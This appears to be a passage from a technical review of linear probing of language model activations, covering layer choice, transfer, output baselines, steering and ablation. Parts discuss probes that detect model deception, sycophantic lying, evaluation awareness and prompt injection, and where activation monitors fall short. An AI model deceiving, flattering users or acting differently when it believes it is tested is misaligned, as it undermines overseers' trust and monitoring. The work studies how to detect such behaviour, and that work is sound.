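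A range of layers, such as 14 to 26, is often a more accurate result than a single layer, such as 19. To estimate the uncertainty in the best layer, a researcher can draw a few thousand bootstrap samples of heldout groups, find the best layer in each, and report the range that contains 95% of those layers. A simpler alternative is to list every layer whose AUC doesn't differ reliably from the highest AUC.

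A layer that works well on one dataset may not be the best for another. Yen's probes classified heldout question-answering examples with an average accuracy of 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, but layer 28 did far better on the claims about years. If a direction has to work on new data, the validation set should resemble that data, and the final test set still has to be separate from the validation set.

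### Onset

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) published a complete curve for OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. They inserted an arithmetic error into an early step of a correct solution, then used probes to distinguish corrupted from clean solutions at a number in a later step that depended on the altered step. The AUCs below are averages over five versions of the model from different stages of training.

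| Layer | AUC | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (token embedding) | 0.517 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.983 | 0.009 |
| 11 | 0.933 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.811 | 0.036 |

At layer 0 an activation contains only its own token, so an AUC near 0.5 means that the token doesn't predict the label. Vicidomini ensured this by ending every sentence with a full stop and reading the activation there. When he left out the full stop, the last word differed between the sentences of a pair, and the average AUC at layer 0 rose to 0.534 across six models. If the AUC at layer 0 is clearly above chance, the scores at later layers may also come partly from the token itself.

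A low AUC at layer 0 doesn't rule out every superficial cue, because attention can bring in information from other words starting at the first layer. The AUC of Bangera and Gupta's error signal is already 0.868 after one layer and 0.952 after two. They describe the signal as a computation of the middle layers, but this seems early for a model to have detected that a step is wrong. The first layers may just be copying traces of the altered step to the later position.

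More generally, a late onset at one token position doesn't show which layer first computed the state. The model may have computed it in an earlier layer at another position, and attention may have moved it to the last token only when a later step needed it. Repeating the sweep at several positions can reveal this.

The apparent onset also depends on the sample size. A researcher might define onset as the first layer whose AUC exceeds the 5% threshold for 32 independent layers. That threshold is 0.67 with 50 heldout examples per class and 0.55 with 500, so if AUC rises slowly across layers, the onset will appear earlier in the larger study even though the model is the same.

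### Plateaus and where the state comes from

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose layer 10 writes a state along a direction $w$ with a separation of 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92. If no later layer writes anything along $w$, the scores $w \cdot h$ don't change, and the AUC stays at 0.92 to the end of the network. A plateau 20 layers long can therefore come from what a single layer wrote.

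To find out which layers write along a direction, a researcher can fix $w$ and follow the gap between the two class means. The change in the gap at layer $k$ is

$$w \cdot \left(\bar o_{k,+} - \bar o_{k,-}\right),$$

the difference between the average outputs of layer $k$ for positives and negatives, measured along $w$. These changes add up to the gap at the last layer, apart from any gap already present in the embeddings. The calculation can also separate attention from the feed-forward network. A large contribution from attention may still mean that the layer copied the state from another position.

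This only works with a fixed direction. An ordinary sweep refits the probe at each layer, so a rise in AUC may reflect a larger gap, less noise around it, or more ways for the new probe to cancel the noise.

### Late declines

AUC can decline in late layers even if no layer erases the state. Suppose, in the example above, each of the 20 layers after layer 10 adds independent noise along $w$, with a variance equal to 5% of the original within-class variance. Together they double the within-class variance, which reduces the separation from 2 to 1.41 and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84. If other coordinates contain the same noise, a refitted probe can cancel some of it, and the decline will be smaller.

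Later layers may also actively cancel the direction. In Vicidomini's study of 14 models, attention contributed more than the feed-forward network at the layer where truth was most readable. One layer later, the feed-forward network's contribution pointed the other way along the truth axis. Removing the component along that axis restored readability in 17 of 18 interventions on individual layers, while removing a random direction changed nothing. These interventions are stronger evidence of active cancellation in those models than a falling curve alone.

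AUC may also fall in the last layers because they turn the activation into a prediction of the next token and displace other information. Miglani and colleagues found declines that could fit this explanation. From the peak to the raw output of the last layer, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.684 in LLaDA-flash and from 0.730 to 0.609 in Stable-DiffCoder. Most of the decline remains with or without the final normalisation, so normalisation isn't the main cause.

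They tested the guess by splitting DiffuCoder's activations into a part that lies along the main output-token directions and a part that doesn't. If the signal had moved into the output-token part, that part should have had the higher AUC at the last layer, but its AUC was 0.741, against 0.811 for the rest. However, DiffuCoder's AUC hardly declines, from 0.842 at the peak to 0.838, so the experiment doesn't explain the decline in the two models where it occurred.

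### Testing a direction at other layers

The sweep fits a new probe at each layer, so a high AUC at layers 12 and 24 doesn't show that both represent the state along the same direction. To test this directly, a researcher can fit a direction at one layer and use it unchanged to score heldout activations from the other. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the AUC, so the probe needs no new offset. If the study standardised each layer separately, the researcher has to convert the weights back to the original coordinates before scoring the other layer.

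| Probe refitted at the later layer | Earlier direction at the later layer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | The direction persists |
| High AUC | Near 0.5 | The state is readable, but along another direction |
| High AUC | Well below 0.5 | Later layers have reversed the relationship along the earlier direction |
| Low AUC | Low AUC | The state is no longer linearly readable at this position |
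| Low AUC | High AUC | The refit failed, perhaps because it had too few examples |

Running the test for every pair of layers gives a square grid of AUCs, with the ordinary sweep on its diagonal. A block of high values means one direction works throughout those layers. High values need to be compared with those from random directions, as with any transferred direction, particularly if the texts vary in only a few ways.

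Cosine similarity between the fitted directions is a common substitute. Cho and colleagues averaged it over models and found three blocks of layers. The average similarity between probe weights was 0.81 within the last 30% of layers, 0.58 within the middle 40%, and 0.18 between the first 30% and later layers. They interpret the blocks as stages that extract token features, integrate meaning and hold a stable signal. The cosines show that the weights change less in late layers, but they can't show what any stage does.

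Sampling error can inflate these cosines when the directions for both layers are fit on the same examples, especially because the residual stream carries much of the same noise from one layer to the next. Fitting the two layers on separate halves of the data avoids this. Shared errors in the fitting data don't raise the cross-layer AUC, because it is computed on heldout examples.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found less stable directions for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. They averaged activations over short stories about each of 171 emotions and looked for the direction that best matched human ratings. In Apertus-8B, on stories the model had written itself, no two layers had valence directions with an absolute cosine above 0.49. They suggest that these directions may be mostly noise. In Gemma-4-E4B, the overall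 arrangement of the 171 emotions stayed similar across all layers, even where the valence direction changed. Similar arrangements at two layers therefore don't guarantee that a probe from one will work at the other.

### Where different states are most readable

Correctness is usually easiest to read from the middle or later layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that AUC was low in early layers, levelled off around the midpoint, and peaked between the midpoint and the end. In eight of the 11 models that Cho and colleagues studied, the best layer was at 46% to 75% of the depth. In the other three, all GPT-2 models, it was the last layer. The final normalisation is worth checking in those three, because Cho and colleagues used the same software library as Yen. They conclude that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, but the GPT-2 models are also the only ones without instruction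 tuning. Within the other families there is no steady trend. The best layer moves from 61% to 75% of the depth between two sizes of Qwen2, and is at 56%, 46% and 53% in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, fitted probes to predict whether a math problem can be solved, using tokens from the model's written answer. They selected layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 36 of 48 in Qwen3-30B, where the AUCs were 0.655 and 0.824. They also fitted a second probe for whether the model *says* the problem is solvable. When the two probes had different best layers, they picked one layer for both, so the selected layers are only approximate peaks.

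The curves for Li and colleagues' supposed metacognitive states, which show accuracy instead of AUC, vary more in shape. In Qwen3-30B, the contrast between answering immediately and taking time could be read perfectly from the first layer, probably because of the wording of the prompts. Accuracy at distinguishing an expert audience from a child rose from 0.64 at the first layer to 0.99 at layer 31. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy for most of the states peaked at layers 4 to 6 of 40, but accuracy for audience peaked at layer 18. The curves for Qwen3-0.6B were nearly flat, and its best accuracy for audience was 0.55. If the heldout set had 80 examples, as their 80/20 split implies, random guessing at 28 independent layers would produce a best accuracy of about 0.61 on average.

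Van der Ben and colleagues measured the correlation between human valence ratings and the main axis along which the 171 emotions differ, and found opposite patterns across the layers of two models. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked at 0.79 to 0.83 in layers 13 to 16 of 42, and on one set of stories it was close to zero by layer 18. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero until about layer 17 of 32 and above 0.60 by layer 21. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the valence correlation was already 0.48 in the token embeddings of Gemma 2 27B. The correlation for arousal, the intensity of an emotion, rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31.

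A correlation with the main axis isn't comparable to a probe's AUC, because the correlation falls to zero if another feature becomes the largest source of variation, even if valence remains perfectly readable along a smaller axis. The correlation's collapse in Gemma-4-E4B may therefore reflect a change in which feature dominates the activations, not a loss of valence. Fitting a probe at each layer would show which happened.

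| State | Model | Best or selected layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted arithmetic error | OLMo-2-1B | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| Correct answer | Llama-3.2-3B | 12 of 28, counted from 0 | 46% |
| Correct answer | GPT-2 | last of 12 | 100% |
| Solvable problem | Qwen3-30B | 36 of 48 | 75% |
| Audience | Qwen3-14B | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% |
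| Prompt injection | GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Valence (correlation) | Gemma-4-E4B | 13–16 of 42 | 31–38% |
| Valence (correlation) | Apertus-8B | 23–31 of 32 | 72–97% |

Dong and colleagues used the same task and procedure for every model in their prompt-injection experiments. Even within one model family, the best layer was 29% of the way through the model at 2 billion parameters, 6% at 9 billion and 28% at 27 billion. Some of this variation is noise, because several neighbouring layers usually performed about equally well. Dong and colleagues recommend using a small calibration set to choose the layer for each model.

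Only the positions of these peaks are roughly comparable across studies, because the height of a curve depends on the sample and the token position. Bangera and Gupta's main analysis had AUCs of around 0.82 at layer 11 with about 174 problems, while their sweep had 0.933 with about 208. They attribute the difference to the larger sample. That is possible if the regularization penalty was weak, because each probe used 256 principal components, probably not far below the number of examples it was fitted on.

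### Whether any depth is a safe default

The best evidence for a default layer comes from Sadeghi and Becker. They fixed the layer at about 44% of the depth in three models from different families before their main experiments, then swept ten depths. Averaged over truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question, the AUC at the fixed layer was within 0.004 of the AUC at the best layer in every model. The gap for any one of the three states could be larger than this average.

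Bangera and Gupta also fixed their layer in advance, at 11 of 16, because it was the median of the best layers in trial runs. The later sweep peaked at layer 6, and layer 11 scored 0.05 lower. Avoiding selection bias was worth that small loss. But a layer fixed in advance can also miss a strong signal. In Apertus-8B, the correlation between valence and the main axis was close to zero at 44% depth, although it was above 0.70 at its peak.

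A researcher therefore can't rely on a fixed depth for a new combination of model and state. A layer near the middle is a reasonable first guess for truth or correctness in a model with at least a billion parameters. If the researcher fixed that layer beforehand, a strong heldout AUC there needs no correction for layer selection. A weak AUC there doesn't show whether the state is readable at other layers, so only a sweep can support the conclusion that the state isn't linearly readable at the tested positions.

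## What a high heldout AUC leaves untested

Suppose a probe has a heldout AUC of 0.95 at a layer chosen on other data, far above what shuffled labels or random directions give, and refitting it on new examples returns nearly the same direction. The researcher can then claim that a stable linear direction predicts the label on data of this kind. Researchers usually also want to claim that the direction works on other kinds of data, reveals something the output doesn't, matches how the model behaves, or plays a part in its computation, but the AUC doesn't establish any of these claims.

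### Transfer to other datasets

To test whether a direction transfers, a researcher keeps the direction, its sign and the layer fixed and uses them to score a second dataset. The researcher then compares the result with that of a probe refitted on the second dataset.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their correctness direction, fitted on trivia questions, with a classifier that saw only the question text, also fitted on trivia, and with the confidence each model stated when asked for a percentage. The AUC ranges below cover six models.

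| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

According to the paper's text, the direction's AUC on birth years is 0.10 to 0.22 higher than the best rival's, but the AUCs in the table differ by only 0.06 to 0.12.

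The paper concludes that the signal doesn't transfer to arithmetic reasoning. This holds for the word problems, but the direction did very well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers themselves aren't the obstacle. The direction might measure how familiar a question is. Among the correct answers about birth years, those with the highest scores in a Mistral model concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Small sums are familiar too, whereas a word problem takes several steps that the model hasn't begun when the probe reads the activation. If the direction does measure familiarity, "correctness direction" is too broad a name, even though the AUC is good on four of the five datasets.

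Deception probes depend heavily on transfer, because it is hard to collect examples of a model lying of its own accord. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted probes on simple pairs in which a model was instructed to be honest or dishonest, then tested them in more realistic scenarios, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. A high AUC in such scenarios is much better evidence than a high AUC on more instructed pairs, but it still covers only the kinds of deception included in the test.

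In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tried a wider range. They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one type did well on the other four, and on some of the earlier deception scenarios. Two further datasets defeated it, with AUCs of about 0.55:

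- **Sycophantic lying.** The model answers a science question. It then sees the question again, this time from a user who claims expertise and prefers a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the new answer counts as a lie.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** A prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then do what the user expects, so the true ones count as lies.

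Both labels are open to dispute. A model that changes its answer because a mathematician disagrees may have changed its estimate of what is true, in which case a truth probe should not react. The labels in the second dataset reverse plain truth, so a probe that tracked plain truth should have an AUC far below 0.5 there. This partly happened in the other direction, where a probe fitted on the inverted data had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

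A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that fitting on a single domain fails to find it. One linear score can separate true from false statements in every domain, but the model need not have one shared representation of truth. Suppose truth shifts the first coordinate by 4 standard deviations in domain A, and the second coordinate by as much in domain B. A probe fitted on A is at chance on B. The direction (1, 1) separates true from false by $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ standard deviations in both domains, which is an AUC of 0.98, even though the two shifts are orthogonal. To distinguish a shared representation from separate ones, a researcher has to leave a whole domain out of the joint fit and test on it.

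Further training can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes fitted on the other truth types detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe validated on one version of a model therefore needs retesting on the next version.

When the AUC is close to 1, it understates how much a probe loses in transfer. If the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.92, the separation falls from 2.9 to 2.0. Sadeghi and Becker saw this effect when they used a linear map between two models' activations to transfer truthfulness and sentiment probes from one model to the other. Compared with the target model's own probes, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC but only 65% to 79% of the separation.

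Someone who monitors a single application can skip much of this testing. The probe only has to work on the prompts that application receives, and refitting it on a few hundred of them may be less work than finding a universal direction. Deception is harder to monitor, because the most important lies to catch are likely to be of a kind missing from the fitting data.

### What the probe adds to the model's output

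A language model already produces numbers that predict its errors. The most common are the probability of its most likely next token and the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. Neither requires labelled examples or access to the activations, so a probe for correctness should at least be compared with them on the same examples.

Miglani and colleagues compared their code-correctness probes with confidence scores computed from the model's output. In DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUC was 0.842, barely above the 0.838 of negative token entropy. A second confidence score, computed with the answer masked, had an AUC of 0.798. The probe's lead over entropy is doubtful because the test used only 19 problems and the layer was chosen on the same scores. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model tested on 56 problems, the probe's AUC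 was 0.677, below the 0.703 of the log probability of the completed program. The probes can predict correctness from these activations, but there is no sign that they do so better than scores computed from the output.

Whether a direction outperforms a model's output depends on which output score a researcher chooses. In the trivia study, stated confidence was a weak baseline overall, and several of its AUCs were within 0.002 of 0.5, probably because those models gave nearly every question the same percentage. But on simple sums, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

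Sadeghi and Becker compared a probe with the entropy of the first answer token on questions about little-known facts. They sampled several answers to each question and tested how well each measure predicted whether any answer was correct. The probe did better than entropy in all three models when they counted abstentions, and in two of the three when they counted wrong answers alone. In all three models, the probe was no better than entropy at distinguishing wrong answers that varied across samples from those the model kept repeating.

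Two scores with equal AUCs can still carry different information. To find out, a researcher can fit one classifier on the output scores and another on the output scores plus the probe, and compare their heldout AUCs. A partial correlation answers a similar question. If the probe score $s$, the model's error $\ell$ and its confidence $c$ have pairwise correlations $r_{s\ell}$, $r_{sc}$ and $r_{\ell c}$, the correlation that remains after controlling for confidence is

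$$r_{s\ell \cdot c} = \frac{r_{s\ell} - r_{sc}\, r_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{\ell c}^2)}} .$$

If the raw correlation is 0.5 and confidence has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two variables (ignoring signs), the partial correlation controlling for confidence is $(0.5 - 0.36)/0.64 \approx 0.22$, less than half the raw value.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this control to 14 models. His probes predict each token's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Controlling for the top token's probability and the length of the activation removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's correlation with loss, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8% across models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, at the low end of that range, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Also controlling for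 the entropy of the output lowered it to 0.211.

The remaining signal varied considerably between models. In Pythia, a family of open models trained with the same recipe, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads kept a partial correlation of only about 0.10, while six other configurations kept 0.21 to 0.38. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as undetectable because random and shuffled probes score near or below that value. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, kept improving in the runs that lost the signal, so a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily easier to monitor from its activations.

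These percentages may not carry over to other states. Loss is computed from the model's output probabilities, so confidence will predict it well, but whether a model treats a prompt as a test has no such link to confidence. Controlling for confidence can also remove real signal. If an internal state of doubt causes the model to spread its probability over many tokens, the control subtracts the effect of the state the probe was meant to detect. The state may therefore be present even when a partial correlation near zero shows that the probe adds no information beyond the output.

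A probe's value for monitoring depends on how many more errors it catches for a given number of flags. On question-answering tasks, Carmichael reports that a probe fitted on Wikipedia text catches about one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses, at a flag rate of 20%. This could be no better than chance. If the confidence monitor and the probe each flag 20% of the answers and half of their flags coincide, the probe adds flags on 10% of all answers. That is an eighth of the 80% that the confidence monitor didn't flag, so flagging the same number of those answers at random would also catch about an eighth of the missed errors. A fair comparison would lower the confidence monitor's threshold until it alone flags as many answers as the two together.

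A probe that only matches the output baseline can still be useful if it is available earlier. The correctness direction needs only the question, so it can be used before the model has written the program whose entropy would be measured. If both scores are available at the same time, the output score is the simpler choice.

### Agreement with what the model says and does

If a direction tracks an internal state, its score should be related to behaviour that the state is expected to influence. The correctness direction passes one such test. Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt told them to answer, and those questions had lower scores than the ones they answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also measures confidence. The "I don't know" answers counted as incorrect during fitting, which makes low scores likely but doesn't explain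 why they are lower than the scores for other wrong answers.

The relation between probe scores and model replies looks much weaker for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a peak probe AUC above 0.7 in all six models. A judge model read three replies to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts and rated from 0 to 3 how strongly each reply indicated that the responding model thought it was being tested. The rank correlation between probe score and rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer of any model.

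That number is less damning than it sounds, because so few replies had a rating above zero. If a fraction $p$ of the replies are positive and the ratings above zero count as one category, the rank correlation is tied to the AUC for predicting a positive reply:

$$\rho = (2\,\text{AUC} - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)} .$$

In Olmo3-32B, 6.1% of replies had a rating above zero, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.41. In Nemotron3-49B, 0.17% of replies did, so the maximum correlation is 0.07. The highest observed correlation, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74 if each reply counts separately. The probe does no better at separating the two kinds of prompt.

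The highest correlation for a random direction in Qwen3-32B was 0.134, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, random directions did better than the probe. There is thus little evidence that the direction predicts what these models say about being tested. The comparison is also weak evidence against it, because every prompt was a benchmark item and the probe had to pick out differences within one class. A better test would include user messages and use a model or prompt that produces far more remarks about testing.

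Asking the model directly is also difficult to rely on as a check, because its answers can disagree with the probe. Martorell and Bianchi had eight models hold 100 ten-turn conversations each, and after every turn asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was. Over a conversation, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the scores from their mood probes fell.

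Within turns, the probe score and the model's rating were only weakly related, and the relation depended on when the probe was read. When averaged over the reply before the rating question, the probe score had a significant positive association with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and mood, and explained 2.0% of the rating's variance on average. When read at the token where the model was about to give the rating, it had a significant positive association in 19 combinations and explained 13.6% of the variance.

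The question itself seems to be responsible. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive replies normally had a median correlation of 0.50. When Martorell and Bianchi inserted the rating question, the score after the question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply had nearly the same effect. So the rating mostly reflects the model's state after being asked, rather than the state the researcher wanted to measure.

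The ratings are also not specific to their own moods. A rating had its strongest association with the probe for its own mood in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations per standard deviation of the interest probe, but by 0.10 per standard deviation of the wellbeing probe. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better.

We can't tell from this which of the two measurements is wrong. The probe may be detecting cheerful wording, and the rating may be a plausible number that has little to do with any internal state. If the two matched before the question, each would support the other. They don't, so the rating can't serve as a check on the probe.

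Probes are useful because models don't always say when they take a prompt for a test. A low correlation between probe scores and what models say therefore doesn't show that a probe has failed, but showing that it detects the state requires other evidence. That evidence could come from actions, such as a model behaving differently on prompts with high scores, or from a model trained to reveal the state, as Donnelly and colleagues attempted.

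### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can detect information that the rest of the network does not use. To test whether the network uses a direction, researchers add it to the activations (steering) or remove it from them (ablation) and observe how the output changes.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the best direction for probing is also the best for steering, using their family of directions that runs from a covariance-corrected discriminant to the difference of means. Stronger steering changes more than the intended concept, so they compared the directions with side effects held equal, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. At the main layer, in all three models and for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were. For truthfulness, the direction with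 the best regularisation for probing, $\lambda = \tau$, shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

A sweep over ten depths gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The criterion requires the best steering directions to lie "at or beyond" the best probing ones, so a tie would also count. This is therefore strong evidence that steering doesn't favour the discriminant end, but somewhat weaker evidence that the best steering and probing directions always differ.

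A probe direction $w$ can classify well but steer weakly because a good filter uses part of its length to cancel noise. If the model's behaviour responds only to movement along the difference of means, a push of fixed length along $w$ has an effect proportional to the cosine between the two. Sadeghi and Becker found that this rule predicts where steering works best in all six cases, although sentiment was a partial exception because the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. Intermediate directions did 27% to 56% better still, but most of that gain disappeared when the probing and steering texts were the same.

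Other attempts to steer with readable directions have had mixed results:

- For code, Miglani and colleagues measured the share of generated programs that passed their tests. It was 0.433 without steering, 0.388 with a push towards "passing" and 0.298 with a push towards "failing". Random directions of the same length left it at 0.429.
- Ying and colleagues found that truth directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the direction that worked in every domain slightly lowered performance.
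- In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the judge's average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, even though the probe score hardly predicted that rating.
- In Martorell and Bianchi's models, steering along a mood direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. In the two models where they tried random directions, only four of eight mood directions had a larger effect than all of them.

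If adding a direction to the activations changes the model's output as intended, later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary use, because adding it may produce activations that never otherwise occur. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Miglani and colleagues suggest that one direction for "correct" is too coarse to repair code, because programs need different fixes, such as a changed boundary condition or a different algorithm.

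Ablation looks like the more direct test. The researcher projects the probe's direction out of the activations while the model runs,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w ,$$

where $\hat w$ is the direction scaled to length one, and measures how much worse the model performs. Many studies take a large drop to mean that the model needs the information, and no drop to mean that it doesn't.

Jiang uses a two-coordinate example to show that ablating a probe's direction can hurt performance without removing the information, and can leave performance unchanged even when the model depends on that information. Suppose a label $y$ is written twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can recover $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. Performance collapses if the later layers read the first coordinate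 and doesn't change if they read the second. Jiang observed both outcomes in small networks. When a transformer was trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, ablation reduced its accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before. In networks that tracked whether a string contains an odd number of ones, ablation left performance unchanged even though the networks depended on the information.

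A researcher can detect the problem by refitting the probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe succeeds, the activations still contain information about the state, and the ablation removed only one way of reading it. With two classes, removing the *difference of means* instead avoids this problem at the ablated layer. In Jiang's example, that difference is proportional to (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0). But later layers may copy the information back from other token positions, so the refit should also cover the layers after the ablation.

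Jiang's remedy is to remove a direction, refit the probe, remove the new direction, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting dozens of directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so he compares the result with deleting equally many random ones. On two tasks, the information had looked irrelevant to the networks because removing a single direction lowered their accuracy by only 0% to 4.9%. Removing the whole set showed that it was essential, eliminating 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets.

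The method also has limits. The networks' activations had only 128 dimensions, and the procedure usually removed more than half of them. In several cases it reached its cap of 100 directions while the label was still partly readable, and in one recurrent network a new probe was still 86% accurate. In another run, no probe beat chance after the procedure removed 23 directions, but the network solved the task as well as before, presumably because it used the information in a nonlinear form or took it from elsewhere. In two pretrained models of about 150 million parameters, the procedure removed 71% and 89% of the above-chance accuracy on one task, but it reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs on such models.

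The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. In the pretrained model Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, so a researcher who intervened only at layer 11 would have underestimated the effect.

A direction doesn't have to be causal to be useful for monitoring. If its score reliably rises before the model makes an error, it can trigger a warning whether or not any later layer uses it. The fact that Miglani and colleagues' probe can't repair code wouldn't make it a worse alarm. But a direction that is only correlated with a state stops being reliable if the link between them breaks, which can happen with new prompts or further training. Transfer tests are therefore more useful than steering for evaluating a probe as an alarm, while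 changing the model's behaviour requires testing the intervention itself.
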